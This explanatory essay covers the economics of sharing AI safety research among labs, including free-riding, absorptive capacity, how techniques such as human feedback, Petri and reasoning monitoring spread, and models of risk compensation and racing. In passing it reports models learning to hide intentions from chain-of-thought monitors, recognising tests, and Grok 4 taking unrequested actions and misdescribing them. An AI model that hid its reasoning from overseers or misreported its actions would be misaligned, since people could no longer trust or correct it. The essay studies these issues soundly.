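Some safety researchers worry that labs hoard important safety results for commercial gain. Results may also go unpublished because the team moved on to the next model before writing them up, because the improvement is too small to interest a journal or conference, or because the technique works only with one company's software. Some results are too dangerous to publish in full.

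A lab that was hoarding would hold back its most useful results until rivals had caught up, whereas a lab that was short of time would leave its least useful ones unpublished. Outsiders cannot test which account is right because they do not have a list of unpublished work. French-Owen's remark fits either account, since he described how much went unpublished, not which results.

The Anthropic researchers' comments support the more mundane explanations. So does the fact that a technique rivals would soon find for themselves is hardly worth either hiding or writing up. The reports about DeepMind and the interviews with car companies show that commercial motives are real, though only the interviews clearly concern safety.

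Lack of time and modest findings probably explain why most unpublished results stay unpublished, but they explain much less about the few results that matter most. A lab will find the time to write up a major technique if it wants to, and major techniques are the most likely to give it a valuable lead. Deliberate withholding could therefore be rare and still cause most of the harm from unpublished work.

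A lab may withhold a safety result because the paper is expensive to write or because publishing would give up a competitive lead. The first problem is much cheaper to solve. If a paper costs $500,000 to write, a funder can get the result published by paying for the writing. If publishing would lose the lab a lead worth $20 million and bring it $15 million in protection, the funder has to offer more than $5 million to make up the difference. An auditor with access to a lab's internal research could find out which case is more common by asking for a list of unpublished safety results and the reason for withholding each one.

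## Why a lab must do its own research to use another lab's

Anyone can read a published technique for free, but using it takes further work. When Britain gave the United States the plans for its jet engine during the Second World War, redrawing them to suit American practice took ten months, according to *Mapping The Two Faces Of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000). A lab that reads a competitor's paper also has to adapt the method to its own models, software and products.

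Economists call a firm's ability to find, understand and apply outside research its absorptive capacity. Firms build it largely by doing research themselves. A lab that cuts its alignment team to free-ride on its competitors may therefore lose the ability to use what they publish.

### Research as a way to learn

Most economists once assumed that leaked knowledge cost a firm nothing to pick up. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued instead that firms do research partly in order to learn from competitors, universities and government labs. In the notation of the earlier model of *N* labs, their idea is

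$$K_i = s_i + \gamma(s_i)\left(\beta\sum_{j \neq i} s_j + T\right)$$

As before, *K*ᵢ is the knowledge that lab *i* can use, *s*ᵢ is its own research and β is the spillover rate. The formula adds *T*, relevant knowledge from outside the industry, and γ, the share of *T* and of other labs' spillovers that the lab can absorb. This share lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the lab's own research. The earlier model in effect set γ to 1, so a lab could use everything that leaked.

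Suppose a lab's rivals have published research worth $100 million. If the lab spends nothing on its own research, it can use only a tenth of theirs, or $10 million worth. If it spends $10 million, it can use half of theirs, and it also has $10 million worth of its own. Its usable knowledge has then risen from $10 million to $60 million, and $40 million of that increase is its rivals' work.

Published research now affects the lab's spending in two opposite ways. The more its rivals publish, the less it needs to find out for itself, which is the usual reason to free-ride. But it also has more to learn from them, and it can learn only by doing research. To compare the two effects, suppose as before that each doubling of usable knowledge adds the same value, with *B* at $100 million. The lab's gain from spending $10 million, before subtracting the cost, is then:

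| Rivals' published work | If the lab can absorb everything free | If absorption depends on its own research |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $41m | $230m |
| $100m | $9.5m | $179m |
| $500m | $2m | $165m |

In both cases, a lab gains less from its own research as rivals publish more, so it is still tempted to free-ride. If it can absorb their work without doing research, the gain soon drops below the $10 million cost and the lab stops spending. If it has to do research to learn from them, the gain never falls below $161 million, however much they publish.

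Under these assumptions, rivals' publications can even lead a lab to spend more on its own research, if doubling that research would more than double the share of their work it absorbs. Suppose a lab that spends $5 million can absorb 12% of its rivals' work and one that spends $10 million can absorb 50%. The second $5 million is worth $69 million to the lab if its rivals have published nothing, and $126 million if they have published $100 million worth of research. A lab therefore has the most reason to do research in order to learn from its rivals when a small research team gets very little out of the papers it reads and a somewhat larger team gets a lot.

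### When rivals learn too

The calculation so far leaves out the effect of a lab's research on its competitors. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, include this effect in a model where firms first do research that lowers their costs and then compete for customers. They show that when a firm must do its own research to use a rival's, its own research becomes more valuable to it and the rival's becomes less valuable relative to its own.

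They illustrate this with a formula from the economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang. If a lab spends *s* on research and its rivals spend *R*, the rivals' research that could be of use to it is

$$y = (1-\delta)\,s^{\delta}R^{1-\delta}$$

where δ measures how hard the research is to absorb, from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). The lab's costs then depend on *s* + β*y*. At any difficulty above 0, a lab that does no research gets nothing from anyone else's.

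The effective spillover is the value to a lab of one more dollar of a rival's research, divided by the value of one more dollar of its own. For two labs that spend the same amount and publish everything, so that β is 1, it works out as

$$\tilde{\beta} = \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{1+\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The table applies the formula at different levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty of absorption, δ | Value of own research, compared with δ = 0 | Effective spillover | Return to both labs, as a multiple of the return to the lab that pays |
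|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When the effective spillover is above a threshold, a firm does less research than it otherwise would, for fear of helping its rivals. Below the threshold, it does more, because lower costs let it take sales from them. In the simplest version, in which firms choose how much to sell and prices fall steadily as sales rise, the threshold is one half. If two labs publish everything, the effective spillover between them falls below one half once the difficulty reaches only about 0.23. Even moderately difficult research may therefore give labs little commercial reason to hold back.

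As research gets harder to absorb, the last column of the table falls, which means the lab that pays for the research gets a larger share of the total return. Its share grows only because the other lab benefits less. A safety technique that no other lab could use would create no free-riding problem, but it would make only one lab's models safer.

Cohen and Levinthal also expected learning from others' research to be a stronger reason for a firm to do its own when a rival's progress hurts its profits less, for example because the market has many competitors. The leading AI labs compete closely, so their fear of helping a rival is probably strong for research that improves products. That fear disappears for research that only prevents catastrophes, although each lab would still prefer that someone else pay for it.

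### Evidence from firms and countries

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) tests the model on American manufacturing. It combines data on the research spending of 1,719 business units at 318 firms in 1975–77 with a survey by the economist Richard Levin and colleagues. The survey asked managers of research labs how much various sciences and outside sources of knowledge mattered to progress in their industry.

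Cohen and Levinthal could not directly measure how hard it was to learn from each source, so they assumed that learning was harder when the knowledge was less tailored to a firm's needs. Basic science is usually less tailored than applied science. If firms do research in order to learn, they should do more of it where useful knowledge is harder to absorb, and the data fit this prediction. Managers rated the relevance of each science on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, and each extra point for an applied science with spending that was lower by about 0.08% of sales.

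Computer science was an exception. Cohen and Levinthal had classed it as an applied science, but their estimate for it resembled those for some basic sciences. They suggest the field was moving so quickly that firms needed more research staff to keep up. AI research moves quickly too, so a lab that stops doing alignment research may struggle to follow new work within a year or two.

Leaks to competitors discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science. Cohen and Levinthal also looked at four industries separately. In two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where leaks were greater. This result fell just short of statistical significance when they included units that did no research. They measured leaks indirectly, from managers' views of how well patents, secrecy and other protections worked. The evidence that firms respond to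 the difficulty of learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaks can raise research spending overall.

Leaks of findings to rivals discouraged research more in industries that a few firms dominated. If the pattern holds for AI, labs would worry less about helping a rival commercially if there were more of them, even though each would also have more rivals that might pay for the research instead.

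Countries also seem to need their own research to use research done elsewhere. In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004) studied industries in twelve developed countries. Their working paper describes data on 13 manufacturing industries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry, they identified the country with the highest productivity, meaning the most output from given amounts of labour and capital, and examined whether research helped the other countries catch up.

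Write *A* for an industry's productivity, *A*ꜰ for the leader's, ρ for the return to research through new inventions, and λ for its effect on catching up. Their equation implies

$$\text{return to research} = \rho + \lambda \ln\left(\frac{A_F}{A}\right)$$

The leader has nobody to catch up with, so its return on research is only ρ. An industry half as productive as the leader gets an extra 0.69λ. Griffith and colleagues found that both effects were positive and statistically reliable across a wide range of tests. The United States was usually the leader, so studies of American firms may underestimate the return on research elsewhere. But the data cover whole industries, which can learn from abroad in ways that a single company cannot, such as by training more engineers. Griffith and colleagues also found that education helped industries catch up.

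Firms may still spend too little on research even when they need it to learn from others. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that even if leaks lead firms to do more research, the total can still fall short of what is best for society. They also warn that a country far behind may gain so little from outside knowledge that it has no reason to start investing. Cohen and Levinthal described a similar problem for companies, because a firm that knows little about a field may not notice what it is missing. A new lab without alignment researchers could read about a technique and fail to see that its own models need it.

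### What it takes to reproduce a safety method

In 2020 OpenAI reported that training with human feedback had taught models to write better summaries of Reddit posts. Along with the paper, it released code, the human comparisons of summaries and one of the trained models. In 2024 a team led by Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published an open reproduction. The team rebuilt the training process from scratch and listed more than 20 implementation details that a newcomer would have to get right. Details that look trivial can matter. For example, if the software treats the end-of-text marker as blank padding, the model may never learn to stop writing.

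The reproduction succeeded. The team's two larger models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote better summaries than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The leading labs had been using human feedback for some time by then, so the gap of more than three years is weak evidence of how long a well-funded competitor would need.

Huang's team needed people who could tell a bug in their own code from a flaw in the method, which takes the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins found among laser builders. It also needed enough computing power to train each model several times. The team could change the models' internals because it used open models, which anyone can download. A researcher who can only send questions to Claude or ChatGPT cannot repeat a training method on those models or study what happens inside them. The team could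 also check whether its copy worked by comparing its results with OpenAI's released model.

Any leading lab has skilled engineers, many chips and full access to its own models, because it needs them to build products. Much of its ability to use other labs' alignment research therefore comes from its capability research. This is probably one reason training on human feedback spread so quickly among the labs. A lab could also spend almost nothing on alignment and still copy a rival's training method.

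A lab also has to judge the result. Anyone can say which of two summaries is better, but it takes an expert to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving its users or has only learned to hide it, as OpenAI's model did when the company penalised its chain of thought. Public tools such as Petri help, but someone still has to choose which situations to test and interpret the transcripts. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm gains absorptive capacity as a by-product of its ordinary work only when the new knowledge is close to what it already does. Otherwise it has to build that capacity deliberately, and it may not think of doing so. A lab that treats alignment as a side issue is more likely to lack skill in evaluation than in engineering.

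Hiring one expert may not fill the gap. Firms often rely on a few people to follow outside research and explain it to everyone else, but Cohen and Levinthal note that the listeners need some background to use the explanation. An alignment researcher can tell a product team about a rival's monitoring method, but if nobody on the team understands what the monitor is meant to catch, they may install it badly or turn it off when it slows the product down.

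### Can AI agents do the absorbing?

A lab without alignment staff might use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program set agents to work on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks, or standard tests, already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve several safety benchmarks at once while keeping most of the model's general ability.

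The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark, to audits based on longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. The comparison favored the agents, since it set each person's single attempt against the agents' best. Still, it suggests that a lab with few experts could make real progress on a failure that someone else has already learned to measure.

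These agents devised their own fixes instead of copying a rival's, but fitting a published method to a new model seems no harder than devising one. If agents can turn a public benchmark into a fix, a free-riding lab might not even need the method. The benchmark would be most of what it needs, and a lab that published a good test would also give away much of the value of the fix.

Agents did much worse when they had no benchmark to aim at. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team from Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The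 agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8; Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the split between engineering and judgement fits the first experiment, where other people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Applying a published technique is mostly engineering, so agents probably already reduce the work involved. They seem to help much less with recognising which paper matters or what a surprising result means.

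A lab that relied on agents for judgement as well might not find out when they were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly even if the agents are not sabotaging it. Much of the work is hard for people to supervise and has no clear standard of success, so the agents could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with a critical error that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. The paper does not test this experimentally, but it identifies a real danger for labs without their own experts. If agents install a safety technique wrongly, such a lab may release a model that it would have held back had it known the technique was missing.

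### If absorption becomes cheap

Suppose agents let any lab use 90% of what its rivals publish, whether or not it does research. In the earlier example, a lab that spends nothing now has $90 million worth of usable knowledge instead of $10 million. Its gain from spending $10 million falls from $179 million to $10.5 million, which barely covers the cost, so it has almost no reason to contribute.

The effect on a whole industry depends on how the other labs respond. Take four identical labs that publish everything, with *B* still at $100 million, and suppose for simplicity that each can use a fixed share of its rivals' work:

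| Share of rivals' work that a lab can use | Spending by each lab | Spending by all four | Usable knowledge of each lab | Usable knowledge if all four acted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $77m | $308m | $100m | $130m |
| 90% | $27m | $108m | $100m | $370m |

When the share rises from 10% to 90%, the labs cut their spending by nearly two-thirds and end up knowing exactly as much as before, so their models are no safer. Cheaper absorption also raises what the labs could achieve by cooperating, so free-riding deprives each lab of $270 million worth of knowledge, up from $30 million.

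By contrast, a fifth lab that funds no alignment research can use $31 million worth of the others' work at 10% and $97 million worth at 90%, even though the others do much less research at 90%. Free-riding and wider use increase together, and the labs that gain most are those that were least able to use what others published. If new labs are likely to be of this kind, easy absorption makes their arrival less dangerous, because they start with nearly the same safety knowledge as the established labs.

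Agents may also make original research cheaper. If each dollar bought twice as much research, the labs in this model would spend the same amounts and each would know twice as much. So it matters a great deal whether agents mainly help labs to copy or to discover. At present agents seem better at engineering than at answering open questions, which favours copying, except where a good benchmark lets agents find a new fix by trial and error.

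## How published safety techniques spread and what their spread does to risk

AI agents may make a published safety technique easier to copy, but a rival lab still has to want to use it. The histories of four techniques show who adopted them, how long adoption took, and how much it depended on whether the technique also improved the product.

### Human feedback and written principles

OpenAI and DeepMind shared the cost of developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they published in a 2017 paper. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Google funded DeepMind. Few others used the method for several years, partly because nobody yet had a chatbot good enough to be worth training with it. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on the paper at OpenAI, helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic published its own version in April 2022. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released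 that November, made the method's commercial value obvious. Meta released Llama 2, trained with more than a million human comparisons, in July 2023. The method took over five years to become standard, but Meta's full-scale version came only eight months after ChatGPT.

Anthropic paid for constitutional AI and published it in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and a model also does much of the work of comparing answers instead of people. A year later, Google's report on its first Gemini models described a recipe loosely inspired by the method, with Google's content policies in place of Anthropic's principles. DeepSeek reported using constitutional AI in December 2024, mainly to score answers it could not check automatically. Both labs had a commercial reason to copy the method, since a model's judgements cost far less than people's.

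OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. By April 2026, xAI was training Grok to refuse harmful requests with a method "similar in spirit" to OpenAI's, according to the model's safety report, *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For some subjects, xAI also used techniques like those in an August 2025 OpenAI paper on giving safe partial answers instead of refusing outright. Anthropic later hired Andrea Vallone, who co-wrote both papers, while xAI may have needed only the papers.

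Leading labs now combine human feedback with automated feedback. xAI, for example, trains Grok on both human and synthetic reward signals.

### Auditing tools and monitoring of written reasoning

A tool with little commercial value can also spread quickly if it costs little to use. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Six months after Petri's release, xAI was auditing Grok 4.20 with an internal tool built on Petri 2.0, which was then less than three months old.

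Petri is easy to try. A single command in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has one Anthropic model audit an OpenAI model for sycophancy and another Anthropic model score the result. Researchers can also use only the parts they need. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misbehaviour that models pick up from cheating in training, used 101 of Petri's 173 scenarios and eight of its 38 scoring scales. Some of the scales it left out measure harmless traits, such as how funny a model is.

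The spread of techniques for monitoring a model's written reasoning is harder to trace between labs, because such monitoring is an obvious thing to try. In a March 2025 experiment, OpenAI had one model read another's chain of thought and caught cheating that was much harder to spot from actions alone. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Anthropic and xAI now count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. Outsiders can do less of this work, because OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from customers since 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

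This technique also requires labs not to penalise the reasoning, because doing so may teach a model to hide its intentions, as OpenAI's experiment showed. During training, xAI has a model judge how harmful Grok's behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly, but xAI does not say whether the judge also reads the reasoning. Outsiders could therefore struggle to tell a rival that ignored OpenAI's warning from one that followed it.

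OpenAI reported in 2026 that monitoring of written reasoning had become less reliable. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere, and advises readers to weigh those results alongside the limits of OpenAI's monitoring and evidence that the model can recognise tests. xAI has a similar worry. Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9% of its audits, but it may have noticed more often without saying so. Several labs adopted monitoring of written reasoning within about a year, and they may soon have to pay for a replacement.

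| Technique | Who paid | First published | Evidence of use by rivals | Benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | Anthropic, April 2022; Meta, July 2023 | Large |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Google, December 2023; DeepSeek, December 2024 | Large, through cheaper training |
| Petri | Anthropic and MATS | October 2025 | xAI, April 2026 | Indirect, by finding flaws |
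| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI, then several labs | March 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026; xAI, April 2026 | Some, by revealing why a model fails |

Four techniques are too few to show whether commercial value speeds adoption, and labs may use methods long before they report them. Labs were slowest to adopt the technique with the most commercial value, but its adoption had to wait for a product. Petri's did not, because a lab can run it on a finished model without changing the model. A technique that is expensive to use and does nothing for sales would be a harder test of whether labs adopt published safety work.

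### Why a free technique may go unused

The alignment tax is the money, speed or model performance a lab gives up to use a safety technique. Anthropic measured it for the constitutional classifiers it described in a paper in early 2025. They added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of users' requests. Other labs could read the paper for free, but a lab that built similar classifiers would pay for the extra computing for as long as it used them.

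Suppose labs must now pay to adopt the technique in the earlier worked example. A lab that adopts it gains $7 million, in better products and lower risk to itself. If adoption costs $10 million, no lab will use the technique, even though each lab's use would be worth $102 million to the world, and so nobody has a reason to develop it. If adoption costs $6 million, all four labs will use it, and one of them will find it worth paying the $10 million to develop it. After adoption and development costs, the world is $374 million better off. Research that makes a known technique cheaper to use can therefore be as valuable as inventing one.

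Adopting a safety technique may also make a product less useful. xAI made Grok 4.20 better at following system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. As a side effect, the model went along with misuse in 32% of tests where those instructions encouraged it, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. A fix that made Grok more willing to disobey might annoy customers whose instructions are harmless. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that such trade-offs can push one developer towards a riskier approach, and its competitors may then follow, even if most of them would prefer to be careful.

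Safety practice remains very uneven, although every lab can read the same papers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Six companies got an F for their plans and research on preventing existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns on these risks, and its index also rewards disclosure and good governance, so the grades are only a rough guide to which techniques a company uses.

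xAI comes close to the free-rider that funds little research but applies other labs' results. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, though xAI did not return its survey, which might have named one. Yet xAI drew on OpenAI's training methods and Anthropic's auditing tool, and it also used tests that both companies had published. The results were mixed. Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in xAI's own chat tests, but it complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public test of models that carry out tasks themselves.

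### What more labs add, and what secrecy wastes

Each additional lab can use every published safety technique, but it also brings another model that someone has to make safe. The case for more labs is stronger when they check each other's work or try different ideas.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic used its auditing agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control from any model it examined, but it had some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every one except OpenAI's o3. A company that tests only its own models has more reason to overlook such problems and can't compare its results with those from other companies' models as easily.

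Petri's scores vary with the mix of scenarios, so they are more useful for ranking models than as absolute measures. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used one of its own models and one of OpenAI's to run the audits, and had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it. With models from only one lab, every auditor and judge would come from the company being tested.

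Outside researchers check Petri itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a procedure for validating safety scores when nobody knows the right answer. At least one of Petri's scales passed, while others failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or never registered anything. Anthropic could have done this work alone, but because it published Petri, others could do it without a contract or access to Claude.

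Labs that try different approaches also have a better chance of finding one that works. If each approach has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% with four labs and 94% with eight. If all eight labs try the same approach and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 30%. Labs founded by former staff of older labs may well share those labs' ideas, so the real chance with eight labs is probably between 30% and 94%.

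Secrecy turns some of this effort into duplicated work. Suppose there are eight possible ways to solve a problem, only one of which works, and testing each takes six months and $10 million. Four labs test one approach at a time, in random order:

| What the labs share | Average time until a lab has the solution | Average cost to all four |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 months | $180m |
| Successes only | 13 months | $86m |
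| Successes, failures and plans | 9 months | $60m |

Publishing only the solution saves more than half the money. Sharing failures and plans as well saves another $26 million, because no two labs then test the same approach. That saving is lost when labs keep negative findings to themselves, which is easy to do. If no lab shares anything, doubling the number of labs to eight doubles the total cost to $360 million, and none of them finds the solution any sooner.

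Some repetition is worthwhile. A lab may wrongly conclude that a technique works, or fail with a good one because of a bug, and a second attempt can catch the mistake. But a lab needs the first lab's results to plan a replication, and labs that repeat each other's work in secret do not find out when their results conflict.

### Why safer techniques can lead labs to take more risks

A lab that can control its models better might release a more powerful one, or release it sooner, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This response, known as risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit of a safety technique.

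Safety research can also speed up AI development more directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that researchers can raise a model's score on a safety measure by making the whole model more capable, and that doing so may make other dangers arrive sooner. It recommends reporting a technique's effect on capability as well as on safety. Risk compensation can happen even when a technique has no effect on capability, because it results from the lab's decisions.

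*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version offers the best chance of winning but carries the greatest risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits may learn enough to use the technology safely. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity, varies from case to case.

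In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The safest behaviour that the two can sustain depends on the danger of the strongest version:

| Chance of disaster per use of the strongest version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead; once level, they use the weaker version |
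| About 17% to 20% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits; once level, they use the strongest |
| Below about 17% | Both use the strongest version throughout |

Now suppose that safety research cuts the strongest version's chance of disaster per use from 21% to 16%. The states had limited themselves to a version with a 5% chance, but now they switch to the strongest one, so the improvement has made the race more dangerous. Once the strongest version's risk is below 17%, however, the states are already using it, and any further improvement lowers the risk.

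*Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore predicts that risk compensation will weaken or reverse safety gains when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technology. Fiercer rivals are more likely to be using it already, so sharing a safety technique is more likely to help them. The main results also hold with more than two states. Stafford and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that extra competitors add risk when secrets are hard to keep, because each then has less hope of winning by waiting for a safe version.

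The model concerns governments and weapons, but AI labs face a similar choice about their strongest systems. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos, a system that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, needed tight restrictions. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. Better safeguards can help a more powerful system reach the market. But the safeguards may have removed more danger than the extra users added, so the release was not necessarily a mistake.

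### Why fast safety progress does not end the race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more hopeful theoretical model, in which two companies can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed, whatever they do. There is no danger unless a company's model gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

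A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own model improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves. Let λ be the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that sums up the danger of racing. Both racing and pacing, which means keeping level with safety knowledge, can then last if

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le \lambda \le (1-g)\alpha$$

Below this range, the danger is too small to hold the companies back, so permanent pacing is not stable. Above it, permanent racing is not stable, because a company does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Within the range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Both would usually prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if the other is sure to race.

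Take α = 2 and β = 1, and let the hazard be 0.3 whenever a model is ahead of safety knowledge:

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Lower limit | Upper limit | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Pacing only |

In this case, fast enough safety progress ends the race. But the table assumes that a model slightly ahead of safety knowledge is as dangerous as one far ahead. If the danger rises in proportion to how far ahead the model is, racing may remain possible even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can. Faster safety progress leaves less to gain from racing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps companies from getting far ahead of safety knowledge.

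The two models differ on the effect of safety research because they make different assumptions about what it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets a careful company move faster without danger, so the company gives up less speed by being careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can make a reckless choice somewhat less dangerous, so a company has less reason to avoid one. A method that lets a lab prove an AI system safe before release would fit the first assumption, while a filter that stops most misuse of a system whose other dangers nobody understands would fit the second.

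Neither model includes free-riding on research. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety progress in advance, so the companies in their model cannot change it by spending less or publishing more. The model also has only two companies, so it does not show whether pacing would be harder with six.

### When sharing still lowers risk

A simple calculation shows how strong risk compensation has to be before it cancels the benefit. Suppose a technique cuts the danger of each risky step by a share *s*, and labs respond by taking a share *x* more of those steps. When the risks are small, the total falls if

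$$(1-s)(1+x) < 1$$

Large safety improvements are much safer to share than small ones, because labs would have to take many more risky steps to cancel them out. A technique that makes each risky step 20% less dangerous lowers total risk as long as labs take less than 25% more of those steps. The number of steps would have to double to cancel out a 50% reduction in danger, and increase tenfold to cancel out a 90% reduction.

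However, labs decide how much risk to take based on how much they think a technique protects them. Suppose they believe it halves the danger of each risky step, so they take twice as many. If it actually removes only a fifth of the danger, the total danger rises by 60%. Labs could overestimate a technique in this way if models can recognise when they are being tested, or if the models' written reasoning leaves out what they intend to do. Publication helps because outsiders can find the weakness before every lab relies on the technique.

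The effect on risk also depends on what labs would do without the technique. If they are already using a dangerous model, better monitoring lowers the risk unless they respond by greatly expanding the model's use. If they are holding a model back because they cannot control it, they may release it once they have a partial fix. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it removes much more of the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer. That advice suits safeguards for unreleased models better than tools such as Petri, which labs can use to find dangers in models they already have.

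Sharing can also change how far behind a weaker competitor is. In the model, a capable laggard that badly wants to win takes great risks, but becomes more careful if it catches up. A laggard too weak to compete is harmless until help makes it a contender. A lab that shares a method like training on human feedback, which also improves products, could therefore make a distant rival more dangerous, while sharing a tool that only detects deception would do little to help that rival catch up.

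A leader may be able to ask for restraint in return for sharing its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, because either side can stop cooperating if the other breaks it. A lab that has already published everything has less to offer in return for restraint, though its rivals can start using its safety techniques at once.

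## Reputation, recruitment and customers as reasons to fund safety research

A lab that publishes a safety technique lets its rivals use it but still gets most of the credit. Researchers may prefer to work there, customers may trust its products more, and politicians may be more willing to listen to it. Because these rewards go mainly to the lab that did the work, they can give it a reason to fund research that every other lab can use for free.

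In the earlier worked example, a technique cost $10 million to develop and brought $7 million to a lab that used it alone. If developing it also improved the lab's reputation, and that improvement was worth slightly more than $3 million to the lab, the lab would go ahead, just as it would with a grant of that size.

But outsiders give credit for what they can see. Suppose the lab could instead spend the $10 million on an impressive demonstration that hardly reduces risk. The demonstration brings in $2 million through better products and $9 million in credit. The technique brings in the same $7 million as before, but only $1 million in credit because few outsiders understand it. The lab funds the demonstration, even though the technique would be worth $408 million to the world if every lab used it. Doubling the credit for both projects would not change the lab's choice, because the technique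 would still bring in $1 million less than it cost.

### When spending separates careful labs from careless ones

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an expensive action can reveal a hidden quality if it costs less to those who have the quality. Suppose outsiders cannot tell how careful a lab is, but can see that it spends *s* on some safety activity. A reputation for care is worth *R* to any lab. Each dollar of the activity has a net cost of *c*₁ to a careful lab, after subtracting whatever the lab itself gains from the work, and *c*₂ to a careless one. The careful lab will spend *s*, and the careless lab will not copy it, if

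$$\frac{R}{c_2} \le s \le \frac{R}{c_1}$$

Suppose a reputation for being careful, *R*, is worth $30 million to a lab. A careful lab uses the results of its safety research to fix its models, which is worth 50 cents to it for every dollar spent, while a careless lab ignores the results and gets nothing back. Spending between $30 million and $60 million then lets outsiders tell the two apart. At $40 million, the careful lab pays a net $20 million for the $30 million reputation, while the careless lab would pay the full $40 million. Below $30 million, a careless lab can profitably imitate the careful one, so outsiders learn nothing from the spending. If the net cost is the same for both labs, no amount reliably distinguishes them.

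A more valuable reputation also attracts more imitators. If *R* rises to $100 million, the careful lab has to spend at least $100 million to distinguish itself from them, whether or not it has that much useful work to do. For a company that sells billions of dollars of AI services a year, *R* may exceed the cost of any plausible safety team.
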